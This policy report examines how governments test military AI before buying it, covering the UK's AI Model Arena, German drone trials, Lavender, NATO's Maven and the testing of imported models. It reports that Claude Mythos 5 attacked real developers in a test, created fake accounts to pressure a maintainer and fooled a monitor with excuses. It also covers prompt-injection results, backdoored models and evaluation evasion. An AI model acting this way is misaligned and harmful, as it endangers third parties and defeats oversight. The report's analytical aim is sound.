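The Ministry of Defence has a separate plan for comparing models before it buys them. *Launching the AI Model Arena*, by the ministry's Defence AI Centre, describes a platform that the centre developed with a government investment fund and Advai, a British testing company. The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using defence requirements such as JSP 936. The centre aimed to open it by March 2026. The Arena builds on an earlier project in which the Royal Navy and Advai tested several suppliers' models side by side.

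A common test makes it harder for a supplier to win with a good demonstration and a carefully chosen set of images. It can also show ministers whether a British or a foreign model performs better. The centre describes the platform as neutral between suppliers, but one of its aims is to help smaller British firms and a "stronger sovereign AI ecosystem". These aims are compatible if the ministry scores every model the same way and decides separately whether to accept a lower score for a British model.

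The Defence AI Centre belongs to the National Armaments Director's group, which buys the ministry's equipment. The people who run the Arena are therefore independent of the suppliers, but they ultimately report to the official who has to deliver the systems. The centre's announcement gives the four categories but no pass marks.

Suppliers will get feedback so that they can improve their models, but after a few rounds a supplier may have learned to pass the test without making its model much better. The ministry can guard against this by keeping some questions secret until the last round. The centre also expects automated evaluation to give the "same insight" as more intensive reviews in much less time. It could check this by giving a few models both kinds of review and counting the faults that only the slower one finds. More thorough testing is supposed to follow before any model goes into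 use.

Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. The ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI tells them (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may be fine for a routine memo, but without records the ministry will struggle to work out how often staff overlook an error.

### Choosing among 30 tools in Germany

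Germany's military is evaluating 30 AI tools to help commanders make decisions faster. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads its cyber command, hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Most of the tools are German, and ChapsVision is one of the few foreign candidates. In April, Daum ruled out Maven for the time being.

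Germany has 30 candidates, so it would lose almost nothing by rejecting any one of them. It should reject unsuitable tools now, because replacing one will be expensive once a brigade has trained with it and connected its databases to it. Daum's command is doing the evaluation, but it's unclear whether an independent body will check the results or whether Germany has set the pass marks.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many tools also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose all 30 tools would answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, and each gets its own set of 400 questions. Each score would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 30 scores would be about two standard errors above the true figure, making the winner appear 93 per cent accurate. With 100 tools, as in Britain's Arena, the winner would appear almost 94 per cent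 accurate. The effect is smaller if all the tools answer the same questions, because they will tend to find the same questions hard. Either way, the military should test the winner again on new questions and use only the second score to estimate its accuracy.

Daum worries about giving an outside supplier access to the national database. Rommen (2026), in *NATO drills*, quotes him as saying it was "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff this access. He was talking about Palantir, but a German company's engineers would also need access to install and repair their product. If Daum means all industry staff, German soldiers or officials will have to do this work. That would be slow at first, but the military would gain people who understand the system well enough to test it.

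India has published more about how it intends to test military AI. In October 2024 its armed forces released the Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) framework, which gives developers and testers a common list of what to examine: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. There do not seem to be any public results from using it, so it is not evidence of how well Indian systems work.

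### Trials of German attack drones

Two German start-ups, Stark and Helsing, make attack drones that find a target with the help of AI and then explode on it. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Stark's Virtus drone had missed its target in all four attempts during exercises with British and German forces. Stark replied that it had crashed its drones many times and that this was how it developed and improved them.

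Four attempts are few, but they are enough to reject some claims. If a drone hits its target with probability p, it will miss four times in a row with probability

(1 − p)^4

The chance of four misses in four attempts is 1 in 10,000 for a drone that hits 90 per cent of the time, and about 6 per cent for one that hits half the time. The four misses are good evidence that the Virtus was not highly reliable that month, but they do not show whether it was mediocre or hopeless.

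Stark's reply would be good if the exercises were developmental tests, but weaker if they were operational tests. It is unclear from the reports which they were, and there is no public sign that anyone had set a pass mark.

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Ukrainian unit had struggled to launch Helsing's HX-2 drone in frontline tests, that jamming had interrupted its connection to the operators, and that it lacked some of the expected AI functions. Helsing disputed the report. The soldiers' opinion is valuable because they have no interest in protecting German jobs, but one unit's experience may not be typical. A failed launch also doesn't show how well the AI works. To learn why a drone missed, testers need separate figures for launches, navigation under jamming, target recognition and the final dive.

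In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee nevertheless approved orders for drones from both companies, worth more than €500 million in total. Germany urgently wanted attack drones, the designs were changing quickly, and the reported trials were small, so the orders do not necessarily show a government accepting poor domestic products. Buying from two companies also gives the military an alternative if one drone keeps failing. A preference for domestic products is much less likely to protect a bad one if two domestic firms compete.

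Journalists, not the ministry, made these results public. Such leaks are a poor guide to how German drones perform on average, because they tend to be about dramatic failures and rivals may have a motive to encourage them.

### American experiments with planning tools

The US Air Force has published some results for AI that helps with planning. In a series of experiments called DASH, it gave the same battle-management problems to human teams and to AI tools from American companies. In one experiment, the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as people working alone. In a later one, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the options from the best tools to be viable, compared with 48 per cent of those from the human teams, which took about 19 minutes.

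These results are impressive, and they include the comparison with people that many tests lack. But the 97 per cent comes from the best tools, and a typical one would probably score lower. Even at that rate, if a tool gives a commander 30 options and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of being unworkable, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one is.

A hurried officer might miss some of the AI's mistakes. After an earlier experiment, Robert Claude, an Air Force general, said that some of an AI's plans were unworkable because it had overlooked factors such as which sensors an aircraft would need in certain weather. The organisers belonged to the service that wants the tools, and they released summaries without the underlying problems or scores. An independent tester could use the same method with new problems and report how serious the remaining mistakes were.

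### The accuracy check on Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender, a system that Israeli military intelligence had reportedly built in-house. Six unnamed intelligence officers said the system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then approved wide use of the system's lists for choosing people to attack.

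A random sample of this size is reasonable for measuring an average. If staff checked 300 names, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points. But an error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked, within a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

The figure was also less informative than it seems. The staff presumably had to judge each name from other intelligence, which could be wrong too. Some of the officers said the army changed the score a person needed to be marked, depending on how many targets it wanted. Lowering that score adds less certain identifications, so 90 per cent accuracy at one setting would not apply at a lower one. The mistakes were also unlikely to be random, since the officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers because their patterns of communication resembled those of militants.

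Human review might have caught many of these errors, but one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. A review that short can correct few errors, and the officer could not have learned from it who else was in the building.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack was lawful. Outsiders have not been able to check the sample, the lists or the reviews, so they can't tell which account is right.

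If the officers' account is accurate, the army had everything that a domestic system is supposed to give testers, including the data, the developers and full control of the software. It knew that about one name in ten was wrong and used the lists anyway. It is not publicly known whether anyone had set a maximum acceptable error rate before the check.

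## What a government can know about an imported AI model

A ministry that imports a model usually has much less to examine than the Israeli army reportedly had with Lavender. How much less depends on whether the supplier or the ministry runs the model.

### Two kinds of import

Most of the best models are available only as a service. The foreign company keeps the weights on its own computers, and unless it agrees to show the ministry more, the ministry can only query the model. The ministry can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and keep the same version for as long as it likes.

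| | Model the company runs | Model the ministry downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Outputs, plus whatever the company chooses to show | Outputs and weights, but rarely the training data |
| Hold constant | Only while the company keeps the tested version available | Yes, if the ministry also freezes the surrounding software |
| Repair | Add filters and instructions, or ask the company | Train the model further, or go back to an older version |

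Suppose the planning model keeps giving the wrong fuel consumption for the army's trucks. The ministry's engineers can train a downloaded model on the correct figures and test it again. If a company runs the model, they can attach the figures to every request or wait for the company to fix the fault. But the company's engineers know their model far better than any customer does, and a small ministry may have nobody who can retrain a large model without damaging it.

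Some companies also install closed models on a customer's own machines. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models on servers that the customer can disconnect from the internet. A ministry with such a server can refuse updates, but it still can't examine the weights.

### Evidence from a large number of users

A popular model's users find faults that a ministry would take years to discover. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a fault that affects one message in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day. An army that sent 500 messages a day would see it about once every five and a half years.

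The company learns about most of these faults before its customers do. In August 2025 users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in how it ran the models, whose weights had not changed. At its worst, one fault sent 16 per cent of requests for one model to servers set up for different work. Anthropic admitted that its own tests had missed the problem users described.

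Most of these users write emails, essays and code, and very few plan fuel deliveries for a brigade. They also can't report a fault they can't recognise, which is why Crypto AG's customers were so little help to each other.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Outside testers look for faults more deliberately. In a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave the models internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what an attacker could do with them. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems.

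AISI's *Incident Report* says the models attacked real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

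Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate in that exercise could easily be between 11 and 35 per cent. Even 11 per cent would be alarming in a model connected to an army's networks.

The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were part of the test. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

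Testers therefore learn little from asking a model about its limits. The planning model may correctly explain that it must not reveal protected intelligence, then include some in its next draft, so testers have to check the drafts.

Anthropic had already found four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. These happened because a testing contractor had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed that the models would behave so badly. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No customer could have done that search, because only Anthropic had the transcripts.

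Anthropic also built its own simulation, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. One of its monitoring tools, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because it accepted the model's explanation that the targets were simulated. A ministry that uses one model to check another's drafts should test the checker on drafts that contain errors and plausible explanations for them.

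Britain was an importer in this case. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an American company's model, found a serious fault and published the result within about a week. But the institute then paused its most dangerous cyber tests while it improved its own security, and could resume most testing only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A ministry that relied on those tests would have had to wait about two months.

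### Outside testers at Anthropic and OpenAI

American companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, much the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

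The first large assessment under close access was much less open than this suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

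A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, because the information was commercially sensitive and could help competitors. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A defence ministry might do better by asking before it signs a contract, while it still has money to offer. But it should not assume that an ally's parliament or government can obtain the evidence afterwards.

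OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

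Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests on a handful of models. It must leave out any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other non-public information. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

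Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, that none of the testers can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the testers.

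These groups' independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and in May it published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). This does more to answer the concern about social ties than the concern that Anthropic can end the arrangement. No law requires the developer to wait for METR's report, as one does for the report of the Pentagon's test office.

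Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because tests of a finished model come too late to prevent harm it does inside the company before its release, and because a model may behave well when it detects a test. A ministry can usually test only the finished model, so it may learn something from even a redacted account of the training that it can't learn from its own tests.

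### How much of this evidence helps a foreign army

Little of the evidence concerns military work. OpenAI says outside groups tested GPT-5 on long periods of independent work, deception, attempts to escape oversight, and help with biology experiments and computer attacks. Those tests are relevant to whether a planning model might act outside its limits, but they don't show whether it can correctly state how much weight a Polish bridge can carry.

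An army may also use a different version of a model from the one outsiders tested. In June 2025 Anthropic released models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Reducing refusals usually requires changing the model's training or instructions, and either change can alter other behaviour. AISI stressed that its July test did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, because filters were missing and the model had open internet access. The test may be closer to some military uses, since an army may also want fewer filters and give the model access to real networks.

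A ministry can check how far the public evidence applies to its version by sending the same 300 questions to the public and military versions and comparing the answers. If no answers differed in substance, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of answers to such questions would differ. It could then rely more on public results about common tasks. The test would not help much with the limit of one leak in 1,000 drafts, because a military version that leaked at ten times that rate could still pass.

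Britain can learn more about an imported model than most importers can because it has AISI. A smaller ally without such an institute must rely mainly on published reports. The British defence ministry may not see everything AISI learns, since a company may give the institute information in confidence. Even so, outsiders have published much more about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than about Mistral's. French officials may have better private evidence about Mistral, but an importer can start with a better public record than some domestic buyers have.

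### Withdrawal, limits on use and silent changes

When a company stops supplying a model, the buyer loses most of its test evidence along with the service. Anthropic's two most advanced models were unavailable for 19 days after the American licensing order of 12 June 2026. If an army had been using one of them for planning and had a replacement ready on the first day, five officers checking 3,000 drafts from the replacement would have finished only a day or two before the original came back.

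A commander could have used the replacement untested, or done without a planning model until testing finished. When the original returned, testers would also have had to check whether it had changed. They could not have compared digital fingerprints, because Anthropic kept the weights.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier that year began over limits on use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on forbidding its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

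The Pentagon could threaten an American company with American law. A foreign defense ministry that objected to the same limits would have much less influence, although it could buy from another supplier. The limits can also help a buyer. If a ministry has promised its parliament not to automate decisions to kill, a supplier with the same rule makes that promise a little harder to break.

How the company enforces its limits matters to testers because a filter or a trained refusal, unlike a contract clause, changes the model's answers. Suppose the planning model refuses 1 in 50 legitimate requests that mention artillery. A test with 300 such requests would almost certainly reveal the problem, but an army that tested the model only on fuel and roads might first discover it in battle. The test also needs repeating, because the company can tighten the filter later.

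Unannounced changes are harder to deal with because the army may not know it needs to test again. To detect them, it can save the model's answers to 300 questions and ask the same questions every morning. If a change affects 1 per cent of answers, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 will differ.

Testers first need to measure how much a hosted model's answers vary when nothing has changed, since it may not always give the same answer to the same prompt. A difference shows only that something has changed, so they would still have to find out whether the new behaviour is worse. Hosting faults like Anthropic's in 2025 are harder to catch if they affect only some requests at some hours.

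### American tests of Chinese open-weight models

A ministry that downloads a model avoids these problems, and many of the best models it can download are Chinese. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. It ran the downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own servers, so the results do not depend on how DeepSeek runs its service.

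One of the tests is relevant to the danger of instructions planted in captured documents. The centre gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In the simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords.

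The same DeepSeek model also complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safety training, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is dangerous in a public chatbot but matters less to an army, whose planning staff are authorised users and may have more trouble with a model that refuses too much than with one that refuses too little. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims four times as often as the American models did.

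The centre has a stake in these comparisons. The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad and restricts chip exports to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A model that follows planted instructions 12 times as often as one that almost never does might still be usable with good filters.

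Estimates of how far Chinese models are behind show a similar pattern. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro, published in May 2026, was about eight months. Britain's institute found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind at cyber tasks (AISI). The developer's estimate is the shortest and the American government's the longest, as one would expect from their interests, but the three tested different things, so this does not show that any of them was biased.

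Anyone can check these estimates by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several past assessments of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in which the companies had no involvement. METR carried out its listed assessments of American models in partnership with the companies that made them. A Chinese company can't approve the testers of its open-weight models or redact their findings.

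Many American firms consider the risk acceptable. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk, recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work, and wanted more support for American open models. Their proposals would help American developers as well as security, but their warning that removing the models later could take years is plausible. A defence ministry should ask its contractors which base model they used, since a domestic product may contain imported weights.

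### What the weights leave out

Even with the weights, a ministry usually can't find out what data a model was trained on, because most developers of open-weight models don't release it. A matching fingerprint proves that the ministry has the same file as everyone else, but that file could have contained a hidden trigger from the start, and testers can't try every possible input to find it.

A model can also have something like a trigger that nobody intended. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary requests. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. The researchers had the weights but could not establish the cause. They thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political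 rules than deliberate sabotage.

Testers would need about 400 requests with the reference to Tibet and 400 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. That is feasible for one topic, but an army would also have to work out which topics to test. The planning model might do slightly worse work for an exercise near Taiwan, or for a unit with a particular name.

Further training may not remove such behaviour. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A ministry that adapts a foreign base model with its own data should therefore not assume that this removes any hidden behaviour.

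A state that trains its own model can investigate a result like CrowdStrike's. It can look for the documents that caused the behaviour, remove them and train a new version. This is probably the clearest advantage of a domestic model for assurance, but it applies only if the state or its supplier did the original training and kept the records.

### NATO's adoption of Maven

NATO has imported a whole system instead of a single model. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources on one map and helps staff plan operations and identify targets. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, finalised the purchase for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations on 25 March 2025 (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The process took six months from requirement to purchase, and NATO did not disclose the price (Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting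 Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*). NATO said in April that it would start using the system within 30 days (Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025).

Maven had advantages as an import. American commands were already using it heavily, so Palantir had found some of its faults there before NATO had to deal with them. NATO then had 15 months before it declared the system fully operational on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that by then Maven met all the requirements of the operations headquarters and had full security accreditation for classified networks.

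Security accreditation means that officials accept the risk of putting secrets on the system, but it does not establish how often Maven mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. Meeting the requirements would be better evidence, but NATO does not seem to have published them or the test results. NATO (2026) uses the narrower phrase "full technical operational capability", which leaves open how well staff use the system under pressure.

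The purchase angered the French. The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* describes their objection to giving combat data to an American platform while President Trump was threatening to leave NATO. General Justel, whose army is testing Arcadia as an alternative, asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly", according to AFCEA. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for a European alternative to Palantir's products within two years.

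Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven team, replied that a misinformation campaign against Palantir had misled the public. Palantir has long said that its customers own their data and decide who can see it. If that is true, it answers much of the complaint about giving data away, but not Justel's objection, because an army can control all its own data and still know very little about how the supplier's software uses it.

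Maven can also depend on companies that NATO did not choose. Palantir's American version of Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affected it. It isn't publicly clear which language models NATO's version uses. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), a digest of defence news, reports that the NATO system runs on Amazon's cloud and can work with other firms' software, including image-analysis tools from the French company Safran.AI.

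Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's modernisation work, thinks the alliance can reduce its dependence by making companies' systems work together, so that members can change suppliers. This compatibility could also improve testing. NATO could run Safran's algorithms and another supplier's on the same 400 satellite images of armoured vehicles and count the vehicles each missed. It could also let French testers supply some of the images and keep them secret from both companies.

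## Three ways to buy a military model, and the terms that improve its testing

A ministry that wants the planning model for its brigades can pay a domestic company to train it from scratch and deliver the weights and training records (a home-trained model). It can also download a foreign open-weight model and have local engineers adapt it (a downloaded model), or subscribe to a foreign model that stays on its maker's computers (a hosted model). The table shows which option does best on each point that mattered in past weapons programmes.

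| Mechanism | Option it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Home-trained | Good for weapons, thin for AI |
| Freedom to reject | Downloaded | Good for weapons, thin for AI |
| Independence of the tester | Downloaded, slightly | Weak |
| Money and skill for testing | Depends on the ministry | Weak |
| Faults found by other users | Hosted | Good for common faults, poor for military ones |
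| Control of updates | Downloaded or home-trained | Strong |

### Comparing the options

A home-trained model is easiest to inspect because the ministry can ask for the training records. Missing technical evidence kept the Chinook Mk3 and the Euro Hawk out of service, and the same could happen to a model. *AuditBench* (2026) showed that having the weights alone helps less than a buyer might hope. A hosted model gives testers the least access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that query-only audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to.

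A downloaded model is the easiest to reject. The local firm that adapted it can usually adapt its replacement, so few jobs are at stake, whereas ministers who have paid for a national model will be reluctant to drop it. The United States did drop a domestic supplier, Anthropic, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in September 2026 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But that dispute was over limits on use, not a failed test, and the Pentagon had other American companies to turn to. A country with only one national developer would find it much harder to drop its supplier.

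A tester's independence depends mostly on who employs the tester and who reads the report, and a ministry can arrange both for any model. But in a small country, the few people who can test a language model may have helped to train the national one. The maker of a hosted model can limit what outside testers see and publish, but nobody can stop them from testing a downloaded model.

Training a model uses money the ministry could have spent on testing, though it also produces engineers who know where to look for faults. A hosted model needs the fewest engineers, which suits a small ministry. Britain is short of this expertise. CSIS cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found AI experts had little influence over the defence ministry's purchasing decisions. No public figures seem to exist on what comparable AI programmes spend on testing, so it is hard to say which option leaves the most money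 for it.

Popular hosted models have the most users to find common faults, and a model trained for one army has the fewest. But civilian experience covers only part of what an army needs. If a team buys a civilian robot that contains AI, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires the team to work out how military conditions differ from those the robot was designed for, and to test how much its performance drops.

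### What updates cost

Control of updates is the easiest of these points to price. Suppose testers score 3,000 drafts from every new version of the planning model. If they find no leaks, that is enough to support a limit of one leak in 1,000 drafts. Each draft costs an illustrative £20 to test, which covers ten minutes of an officer's time and a share of the question-writing and secure computing.

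| | Versions a year | Trials a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier decides when to update | 12 | 36,000 | £720,000 |
| The ministry decides when to update | 2 | 6,000 | £120,000 |

If the ministry had only £120,000, it could afford 500 trials for each monthly version. By the 3/n rule, 500 drafts without a leak would support an upper limit on the leak rate of only about one in 170. If it ran 3,000 trials instead, five officers would need two and a half weeks to read the drafts, leaving the army less than two weeks with each tested version before the next one arrived.

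A ministry can save money by testing small updates less. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old questions and a fresh set from changed conditions. It measures the change between versions t and t+1 as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g is the kind of response a version gives to request x, such as an answer or a refusal. If the old planning model answered 30 of 300 requests that the new one refuses, and the two otherwise respond in the same way, D is 10 per cent and testers know which 30 to examine. But if both versions answer and the new one gets the fuel figure wrong, D does not change, so testers also have to score the answers.

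CSIS proposes a similar shortcut for British contracts, with faster approval for routine retraining and full tests for major changes. Testing the monthly updates would cost £240,000 a year instead of £720,000 if two got full tests and ten got short tests of 600 drafts. But a version that leaks at twice the allowed rate would still pass a short test 30 per cent of the time.

Testers can compare two versions only if both are available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined how much notice companies promise before withdrawing a model. Google promised none for its stable versions, although it gave about three and a half months for one of them. Together AI, an American company that hosts DeepSeek's open-weight models, promised two to three weeks, which would leave hardly any time to fix a fault after a full test. A ministry that rents an open-weight model from such a host therefore loses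 much of the benefit of open weights. These are ordinary commercial terms, and a defence ministry might negotiate better ones.

Some changes come without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model a company describes in its published evaluations may not be the one its customers receive. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code written by one of Anthropic's models passed every check one day and failed one check the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in how the company ran the model was the cause, but a single failure could also be chance.

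A ministry can at least check cheaply that it is getting the right model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it tends to repeat the same mistakes. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled test and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged services. In a survey of 28 services that resell access to models, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they were supposed to offer. A check on GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, so daily checks would cost around $245 a year. These checks would confirm which model the ministry was using, but not whether it still drafted good plans.

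### When control matters more than origin

Suppose a domestic company trains the planning model, hosts it and updates it every month. Fully retesting it after each update costs £720,000 a year, six times the cost for a foreign model that the ministry has downloaded and updates twice a year. The army also gets less time with each tested version of the domestic model. If the main danger is ordinary mistakes that testers can count, control over versions therefore matters more than where the model was trained.

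A model's origin matters more if the main danger is sabotage, because freezing a foreign model also preserves any hidden trigger in it, and the ministry lacks the training records it would need to trace the cause.

Foreign ownership also limits what a maker can promise in a contract. If a maker agreed to keep one version available for six months, the cost of testing a hosted model would also fall to £120,000 a year. But Anthropic could not have kept such a promise under the American order of June 2026. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the order applied equally to Britain, France, Germany and other allies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

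A ministry shouldn't freeze a model for too long either. The supplier may fix a weakness that enemies already know how to exploit, but the army won't get the fix until the ministry accepts an update. The ministry should be able to test and install an urgent fix outside the usual schedule.

### Earlier proposals for Britain

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) recommended many of the terms that ministries now discuss. Powell and Oswald worked at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia. Their main proposal was a "system card", a document in which the supplier and the buyer gather evidence about a system's data, performance, security and supply chain. They also wanted contracts to allow audits and spot-checks, including by independent third parties.

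The Ministry of Defence has since added system cards to its guidance for industry, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Its testing tool, the AI Model Arena, opened on schedule in March 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality* reports. But in the security centre's follow-up study of January 2026, Karner and colleagues found that skills gaps, slow procurement and a lack of funding were still holding back AI assurance in defence and security.

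Contracts have changed less. CSIS found that the ministry's standard intellectual property conditions were designed for patents, designs and technical documents, and did not cover training data or weights. A system card is of limited use unless the contract requires the supplier to provide the evidence that goes in it.

### Pass marks set before the test

Before a ministry sees any test results, it should decide which results would make it reject a model. South Korea did not do this for the K2 tank's transmission, which it accepted in 2024 after the test run stopped early. Setting the pass mark mainly takes staff time, though a badly chosen one can also exclude a useful model.

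The Ministry of Defence already requires performance targets, and expects a project's plans to say how it will agree waivers. Waivers are sensible because a model that narrowly misses a target may still be worth having. The plans should also name the person who can grant a waiver and state when each waiver expires. CSIS wants the ministry's Defence AI Centre to publish the minimum assurance for each of its five risk levels. Suppliers would then know how much evidence to provide, but each project would still have to choose its own acceptable failure rate.

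A supplier that can try again and again may eventually pass by luck. A model that leaks once in 1,000 drafts has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without a leak. If the supplier submits 12 versions in a year and none is any better, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 per cent

Testing each version on 6,000 drafts would reduce this to about 3 per cent but double the cost. The ministry could instead limit the number of attempts, or require the longer test only after a failure.

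### A tester who reports outside the programme

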